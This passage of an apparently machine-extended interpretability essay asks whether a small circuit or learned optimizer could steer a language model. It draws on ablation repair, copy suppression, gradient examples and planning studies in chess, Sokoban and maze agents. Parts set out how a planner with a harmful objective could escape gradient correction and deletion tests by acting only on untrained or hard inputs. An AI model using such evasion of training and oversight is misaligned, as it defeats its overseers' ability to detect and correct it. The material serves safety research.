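Here "own" is the part's contribution regardless of the core, and γ is its response to the core. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later neurons and directions that write words related to truth or falsity, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between, and there was no sign of a threshold at which a backup switched on.

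When Ahmad and colleagues gave the core the opposite value, the margin shrank by 53 to 57 percent but still favored the correct verdict on average. They report that reduction as the core's share of the effect on the verdict, which overstates its control. If the core alone determined the verdict, the swap would turn a margin of +1 into −1, a reduction of 200 percent. Measured against that full swing, as with the two query heads in Qwen3-4B, the core accounts for about 26 to 28 percent, which is still a lot for one or two neurons.

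The amount of repair also depends on the model's size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a paper from November 2026, removed heads that retrieve the name in the Mary and John task from six Pythia models. They split the result into separate terms:

harm to output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup − change in normalization

Suppression is the amount that some heads normally subtract from the correct name's lead, and backup is the net change in all the other components. After a loss of 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the full amount and ended up about 0.05 logits above its normal lead. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits lost still reached the output. Suppression normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model, a quarter of its lead, so reducing it could restore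 a lot. In the largest, it subtracted only 0.2 logits. A second model family showed the same trend.

If the trend continued, larger models would be less protected against control by a small circuit. But the trend comes from one narrow task, and McGrath and colleagues found substantial repair in a 7-billion-parameter model on a different task.

### Resistance to an active write

Deleting a component removes a signal that the later layers normally receive, whereas a circuit that steers the network would add a signal, possibly one that those layers have never received. Compensation after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that later layers would counteract such a circuit. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation depended on what the deleted block had been computing, not on the size of the disturbance. Later layers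 might do little to counteract an unfamiliar signal, even a large one.

The experiment with the core is a partial test, because at λ = −1 the core pushes toward the wrong verdict. The counterweights then shift toward the right one, but opposition proportional to a push can only weaken it. For example, if the core adds 5λ to the verdict and the counterweights together add −2λ (invented figures), the net effect is 3λ, which has the same sign as the core's contribution. The counterweights' measured responses leveled off beyond λ = −1, so they would offset less of each further increase in the core's push.

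*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to write against the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both writes have the same length, the second removes about a fifth of the first. When the researchers scaled a layer's write in Llama 3.1 8B from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. The opposition began to weaken at much larger sizes.

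Where the correction occurred, it was also selective. The next layer canceled some of the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly and reinforced others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers write several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. They also suggest that steering might work better along directions that the next layer does not change. A circuit could benefit in the same way if training had led it to write along such a direction.

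Rushing and Nanda offer a more general reason to expect resistance. They suggest that many layers work by reducing whatever error remains in the current prediction. When they tripled one GPT-2 Medium head's output and added it to the head's own input, the head wrote less toward the correct token, but other heads wrote more under the same kind of test. Even if they are right, layers learn to correct errors that occur in training, and a new kind of push may not resemble those errors.

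### Copy suppression

Some heads oppose other components as their main function. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Take the text "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war":

1. Earlier components predict "love", because it has already appeared in the text.
2. The suppression head's query carries this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
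3. The head's OV circuit writes against the token it attends to, which lowers the logit of "love" and leaves "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues checked steps 2 and 3 in the weights. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token drew more attention to that same token than to any other. For 84.7 percent, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens the head suppressed most. When they removed everything the head did except this, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

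This also explains part of the repair in the Mary and John task. When the name movers predict "Mary", two suppression heads lower its logit, so without the name movers they have less to suppress. These two heads accounted for 39 percent of the repair. Backup heads, by contrast, do more when the name movers are gone. They copy the names they attend to, and the name movers' output normally draws their attention away from names.

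Copy suppression works against a small circuit only if the word the circuit promotes appears earlier in the text, because otherwise the suppressing head has nothing to attend to. The head's attention weight also cannot exceed one, so once it attends fully to the word, it cannot subtract more even if the circuit promotes the word more strongly.

The head lowers the scores of correct answers as well as wrong ones. In the Mary and John task, it lowers the score of the correct name, but not by enough to change the model's first choice. It limits confident copying, much as the brake heads in Qwen3-4B limit the influence of the latest label. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla may be a broader check, since they lower the score of the most likely answer, but McGrath and colleagues observed this only on factual prompts.

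### Every component receives the same gradient

Training also works against a circuit that gives wrong answers. The loss L on a prediction depends on the components' writes only through the final stream, x = e + c1 + ... + cN. If the later components do not react, adding a small vector to any one write changes x by exactly that vector, whichever component it comes from. Along the direct path, every write therefore has the same gradient:

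∂L/∂c1 = ∂L/∂c2 = ... = ∂L/∂cN = ∂L/∂x

Suppose "are" is correct and "is" is the only alternative. Let r be the readout direction, d = r · x / σ the logit difference and p = 1 / (1 + e^−d) the probability of "are". The loss is −log p, and with σ held fixed its gradient is

∂L/∂x = −(1 − p) r / σ

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it pushes every component toward "are". The push is strong when the model is wrong and weak when it is confidently right. Letting σ vary adds a term to the gradient that is also the same for every component.

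Suppose component A contributes −4 to the logit difference and component B contributes +1. In this simplified example, each training step adds 1 − p to both contributions.

| Stage | A | B | Logit difference | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4.00 | +1.00 | −3.00 | 5% |
| After 1 step | −3.05 | +1.95 | −1.09 | 25% |
| After 2 steps | −2.30 | +2.70 | +0.40 | 60% |
| After 3 steps | −1.90 | +3.10 | +1.20 | 77% |
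| When the model reaches 99% | −0.20 | +4.80 | +4.60 | 99% |

Training partly corrects A, but half of the improvement comes from B opposing A more strongly. At 99 percent, A still pushes slightly in the wrong direction, and little gradient remains to correct it.

With more components, the others account for more of the change in the output. If ten other components together contribute +1 and all eleven change at the same rate, each has to rise by only 0.69 for the model to reach 99 percent. A's contribution then rises only from −4 to −3.31, so its own behavior has hardly changed, but the combined contribution of the others outweighs it.

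Real components change at different rates. A neuron's contribution is its activation a times the projection of its output vector on r. A gradient step on the output vector changes that projection in proportion to a, and so the contribution in proportion to a². If A is a neuron with an activation of 4 and the ten others have activations of 1, A's contribution changes 16 times as fast as each of theirs and ends at +0.67, on the correct side. Plain gradient descent thus quickly corrects wrong contributions from strongly active neurons. Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each weight's update, narrows the difference in rates.

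A gate that strongly affects the readout also receives a large gradient through the contributions it gates, so training can correct it when the answer is wrong. In the earlier formula for a gate, the derivative of the readout with respect to g is the sum of the gated contributions. If they add up to 4, a small change in g changes the readout by four times as much, and g receives four times the gradient that a direct contribution does.

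### Where the gradient gives no protection

The gradient nearly vanishes once the model gives the right answer with high probability. If A contributes −4 and the other components contribute +12, the logit difference is 8 and 1 − p is about 0.0003. That is about 2,800 times smaller than at the start of the example, although A's contribution is unchanged. Weight decay would still shrink A's weights, but it shrinks useful weights too. On an input where the other components contributed only +3, A would outweigh them and make the answer wrong.

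McDougall and colleagues use the same property of the loss in one of their explanations for suppression heads. Raising the confidence of a nearly certain prediction barely lowers the loss if the prediction is right but raises it by more if the prediction is wrong, so training may favor components that reduce confidence.

Training can correct even rare behaviors if they occur in the training data. A behavior that occurs on one token in 10,000 occurs 100 million times in a trillion training tokens. Deletion tests could easily miss it, but training would repeatedly correct any errors it caused. Inputs that never occur in training provide no gradient, so if a behavior occurs only on those inputs, the weights behind it change only when training adjusts them for other reasons.

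The opposition that other components learn has the same limit. In the example with eleven components, A still contributes −3.31, and the correct answer depends on the other ten. If those ten respond to features that all the training inputs share, a new input without those features could leave A unopposed. A network can therefore behave well throughout training even if it contains a strong push toward the wrong answer, because its other components have learned to cancel that push.

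Finally, training does not penalize a component for dominating. If A determines every answer and the answers are right, the gradient keeps pushing A in the same direction until the model is confident. Under plain gradient descent, a more active neuron grows faster than a less active one, which can widen its lead. If a component was right on every training input but is wrong on a new one, training never corrected that error.

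### Whether training spreads a function or concentrates it

If ordinary training always spread each function over many components, a small circuit would rarely have much influence. One possible cause of such spreading is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. If each component failed 10 percent of the time, a function with independent copies in two components would fail only 1 percent of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggested dropout as the reason for GPT-2's backup heads.

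Dropout cannot fully explain the Hydra effect, because McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout or stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. They speculate that training may occasionally break components by itself and so favor redundancy. Stochastic depth can produce a network that does not rely on any one layer, since the image classifier trained with 23 of its 54 modules active at a time lost no accuracy.

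Other evidence about dropout is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, but those models, unlike GPT-2, also use separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The correction between neighboring layers was missing in GPT-2 and Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout may be the reason. Dropout might therefore strengthen copy suppression but weaken the correction between layers.

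Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found both redundancy and concentration in ordinary models. They searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from an earlier sequence, using prompts with common or rare tokens. The 75 circuits they extracted had different connections, but connections found with one kind of prompt also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance. Many of the remaining connections were interchangeable, so the search could keep one set or another. Interrupting one set may therefore change little, even if the shared core is essential.

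Training can also produce much smaller circuits when connections are scarce. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, needed 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Deleting these circuits' nodes severely damaged performance on their tasks.

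Constraints on training affect whether the same behavior depends on a few parts of a model or on many. Sparse models are trained with a limit on connections that ordinary models don't have, and they are very inefficient to train and run, so their small circuits don't show what a large commercial model would learn.

A small circuit also does not always control its task reliably. One sparse model closed either one or two brackets in Python lists depending on the average of an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Long lists diluted this average, so the model failed to close the second bracket. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment raised it, so the model closed two brackets when one was correct.

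## Whether the small circuit could be a learned optimizer

A circuit can have a large effect on the output without searching for anything. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 regulate confidence, and the two query heads in Qwen3-4B pass on the class of a sentence. Neither compares possible outputs against an objective. For a small learned optimizer to steer a mostly heuristic network, four further premises have to hold:

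1. It can read enough about the situation to tell which outputs would serve its objective.
2. It can carry out a search in the layers available to it, or over many generated tokens.
3. It controls the readout, or the gates on other components, on the inputs where its result matters.
4. Training produces it and does not remove it.

The first two premises make it harder for the circuit to be small. Detecting a repeated label takes a handful of heads, but evaluating plans requires information from many places, and every component that gathers or processes that information makes the planner larger. The most direct evidence comes from game-playing networks in which researchers located plans or goals and altered them.

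### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A move's score depends only on the final states at the squares where the piece starts and lands.

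To find positions that require calculation, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In these puzzles, Leela's side moves, the opponent replies, and Leela's side moves again. If the network looks ahead, the square where this third move lands should affect its choice of the first move.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that strongly affected Leela's preferred move. They then copied the internal state of one square at one layer from the changed position into the original. Copying the state of the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the changed square, the most sensitive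 square in each puzzle gave an average drop of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and setting only the one that links these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

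The planning uses far more than one weight. Some heads attend along the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook, and the network seems to use them to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues counted 78 such heads out of 360, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. When they blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads for the relevant piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested.

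A search requires comparing lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. Considering several sequences is closer to the definition of an optimizer, which also requires the network to rank the alternatives by an objective represented inside it.

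### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. The main network studied is recurrent, unlike the residual networks discussed so far. It has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

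Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the network's state at each square. One probe predicts whether the agent will step onto the square and from which direction, and another predicts whether it will push a box off the square and which way. Together, the predictions form a map of the plan. In levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers then changed the network's state by adding the probe vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long route.

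The agent solved the level by walking the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent for random vectors. Making it push a box the long way worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random vectors. The plans were present in all three layers and seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, as in a search from both ends.

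These changes do not always last. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy in a network of the same design. When they forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. A circuit steering such an agent would have to keep intervening, or intervene just before a move that the agent cannot undo.

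The same agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changes 60 percent faster during those steps. It has apparently learned to give itself more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent assigns values to competing plans, though they had low confidence in this result.

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, part of the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network builds a plan. They sorted its 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, into 59 that hold planned paths and 37 that do not. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

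The weights between path channels extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles send negative values back along a path until it disappears, and where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. The result then reaches four channels that hold the next move. Changing those four channels made the agent take a different move in 99.7 percent of cases.

The paper concludes that its findings settle whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network builds, prunes and chooses between paths, which is most of what the definition requires. The objective is harder to identify. Targets produce positive values and obstacles negative ones, but nothing in the path channels represents the penalty of 0.1 that the agent receives for every step. The agent tends to take shorter paths because they connect first. Even if the network is an optimizer, it is one as a whole, not a small planner among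 heuristics, because most of its channels hold the plan.

### A goal signal in a maze-solving agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a residual network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much like the imagined agent that learned to reach red objects instead of doors.

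About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. That layer has 32,768 activations. When the researchers set just one of them, in one of the 11 channels, to a large positive value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

Editing the channels gave only partial control over the agent. In small mazes, the average probability per step that the agent took the direct path to the chosen square was 0.65 with one channel edited and 0.70 with all 11 edited. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target.

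Mini and colleagues located a goal signal but did not show that the network plans. The rest of the network could be a set of heuristics that turn a location into moves. Still, the result suggests how a learned optimizer might be smaller than a complete planner. If it could write to channels like these, it could use navigation skills the network already had and would only need to choose the destination.

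### How much of the network a planner needs

The smallest effective intervention and the amount of the network involved were very different in these experiments:

| Network | Smallest intervention reported | Parts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | One attention weight of about 1.5 million | 78 piece-movement heads of 360, in all parts of the network |
| Sokoban agent | Four channels of 96 | 59 path channels |
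| Maze agent | One activation of 32,768 | 11 of 128 channels track the goal at one layer; no planner identified |

A small part of a network can control the output by carrying the result of a large computation. Whatever writes to the Sokoban agent's four next-move channels decides the move, but those channels couldn't produce a good move without the 59 channels that feed into them. Both networks with evidence of planning use many parts to plan.

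This is the main objection to the first premise, that a small circuit could read enough about the situation. The best reply is that the circuit need not do all the reading itself, because a planner in a late layer could read from the shared stream what hundreds of heuristics have already computed. Jenner and colleagues think Leela's piece-movement heads probably serve many simpler purposes as well. The part of a network used only for planning could then be small, even if it depended on much of the rest.

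But a planner that takes its inputs from other components can use only what those components represent. A small planner would be unable to use any fact that mattered to its objective but not to the heuristics, just as the labeling circuit in Qwen3-4B could not use parity until researchers added a signal for it.

### Searching with shallow circuits

Some researchers doubt that present language models contain much search. They describe a model as an enormous lookup table of shallow circuits, from which a fast parallel process selects those that suit the input. Each circuit can take only a few steps in sequence because a single pass has a fixed number of layers. This view would explain why models often seem to try one strategy after another without using the details of a failed attempt to design the next. It would also make alignment easier, because training could correct harmful circuits one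 by one and none of them could work against the correction.

Critics reply that shallow circuits can be combined to perform a deep computation. Simple logic gates can be combined into any program, and people also rely mostly on quick heuristics and a small working memory. If the output of each shallow circuit determines which one runs next, the sequence can optimize for a goal that no single circuit represents.

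How much a sequence can achieve depends on what information passes from one token to the next. Attention gives each layer access to what the layers below it computed at every earlier position. This is far more information than the token itself carries, which is at most 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,257.

However, this information can only move upward through the layers. In a standard transformer, what layer 80 computes at one position can reach layer 10 at the next position only through the token the model writes. So in a 100-layer model, a chain of reasoning that never passes through a written token can use at most 100 layers, however long the text is. Each written token adds up to another 100, so a 1,000-token answer allows up to 100,000. The Sokoban agent doesn't have this limit, because it feeds its last layer's output back into its first.

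A search over many tokens is therefore possible in principle. A small circuit could take part at every step, because the same weights run at every position. It would also leave part of its work in the text, where people could look for it. But the critics' reply creates a problem for the small-circuit argument, because if many shallow circuits take turns carrying out the search, the optimizer is the model together with its text, and no small part of the model has to be an optimizer itself.

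#### Planning in language models

Evidence that a model has information about its future output does not show that the model plans. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where researchers can detect such information from places where the model uses it, and finds that the latter depend on the model's size and architecture.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. An internal representation of a later word must both cause the model to write that word and shape the words leading up to it. In one test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, although "a" is much more common.

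Researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. In that model, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases they had got wrong. These effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed. The features for the planned word therefore affect the output largely through other components, not just by adding to the readout direction for "an".

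Longer plans were rare. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, Qwen3 models usually began the second line without a clear plan and retrieved the rhyme near the end. The researchers could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, but the words before the rhyme did not fit it any better. In an earlier study they discuss, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku selected a rhyme in advance and built the line around it.

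Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen3 models have "piecemeal planning abilities", with different mechanisms for different tasks. This is evidence against a single planner that could serve one objective everywhere, at least in these models. But planning improved with model size, and all the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

### When other components overrule the plan

Even a correct plan may not determine the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found, for each layer, the move Leela would have chosen if the later layers had written nothing. In many puzzles, this was the winning move at an intermediate layer, but the full network chose another. Using filters like those in the original study, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

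The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, and probes could still decode the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy. But in 68 percent of the puzzles, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The winning move usually involved a sacrifice. In 63 percent of the puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP layer alone reversed the choice.

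To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers added a vector to the state at layer 13 that pushed it toward caring less about the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the vector but failed 129 that it had solved before. The vector was half as long as the average state at that layer, so a circuit would have to add a very large vector to have the same effect.

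The Leela case is the strongest objection to the third premise. Leela's planner computed the right answer and had a route to the output, but a late layer outweighed it. Leela's usual training procedure would have put 93 percent of the weight on the winning move in these positions, so the training objective did not cause the error. The positions probably never occurred in training, so the late layer was never corrected on them.

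A lack of correction can therefore protect heuristics that overrule a planner as well as a planner with a bad objective. However, Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on one chess network and do not know exactly how it implements the preference for safety. A planner in another network might act later, or might have learned to work through the gates instead.

### Why training might keep a planner

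Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce an optimizer. One is compression, since a short procedure that solves any maze can replace a long list of turns for each one. The other is diversity, which they illustrate with a simple model. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies. It can spend them on heuristics for N different kinds of situation, or on a search procedure that contributes x bits in whatever situation arises. If building that procedure costs f(x) bits, each situation receives

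(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, as an invented example, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best choice is then x = N/2, as long as the cost does not exceed P.

| Kinds of situation | Best x | Bits per situation, heuristics only | Bits per situation, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Search is hardly worth building when there are ten kinds of situation, but it is worth the entire budget when there are 200. In between, the best network mixes heuristics and search. That is the case that matters here, although Hubinger and colleagues were writing about whole networks. They call this a toy model and acknowledge that its assumptions are questionable.

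The strongest objection is that gradient descent may never find the planner, however useful it would be. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They also expect limits on computing time to favor heuristics, and memory between steps to favor search. The Sokoban agent has such memory, and short-sighted moves can make its puzzles unsolvable.

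Language models have usually had less reason to plan, because in ordinary pretraining they predict each next word of a text someone else wrote. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still continues with "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

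These arguments explain why training might keep a planner that works, but not why it would keep one with a harmful objective. Gradient descent would correct such a planner unless its objective and the intended one led to nearly the same outputs in training, as with the red doors.

### A planner used only on hard cases

A network could handle most inputs with heuristics and use a planner only when the heuristics give no clear answer. The "an" experiments show something similar on a small scale. Changing the planning features had almost no effect when the right article was "a", which the models are more likely to output anyway.

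Such a planner would look unimportant in an average over all decisions. Suppose that 2 percent of decisions are hard. On easy ones, the heuristics contribute +4 or −4 to the readout and the planner contributes nothing. On hard ones, the heuristics contribute only +0.5 or −0.5, and the planner contributes +2 or −2. If the signs are random, the planner supplies 94 percent of the variance on the hard decisions and determines the sign of the readout on all of them, but it supplies only 0.5 percent of the variance overall. By the earlier definition, it dominates over the hard inputs but not over the full set of inputs.

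A long task gives the planner many opportunities to steer. In a task with 200 independent decisions, an average of four are hard, and 98 percent of such tasks contain at least one. If these are the points where the task can take different courses, such as which approach to try, the planner may determine the result even though the heuristics choose nearly every word. It would do so by choosing among the courses that the heuristics leave open.

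The forgotten puzzles show where this kind of steering fails. A case is hard in this sense when the heuristics don't clearly favor any answer, but in those chess positions they strongly favored a wrong move. In the example, the heuristics would contribute −4, which would outweigh the planner's +2.

If the heuristics determine when the planner runs, it may have no influence over an easy decision that matters a great deal to its objective. The planner may also take its objective from the task, solving whatever problem the rest of the network gives it. It would then affect many outputs without pushing them toward a goal of its own. A dangerous learned optimizer would need an objective that stayed the same across hard cases, and piecemeal planning mechanisms like those in Qwen3 provide no evidence of one.
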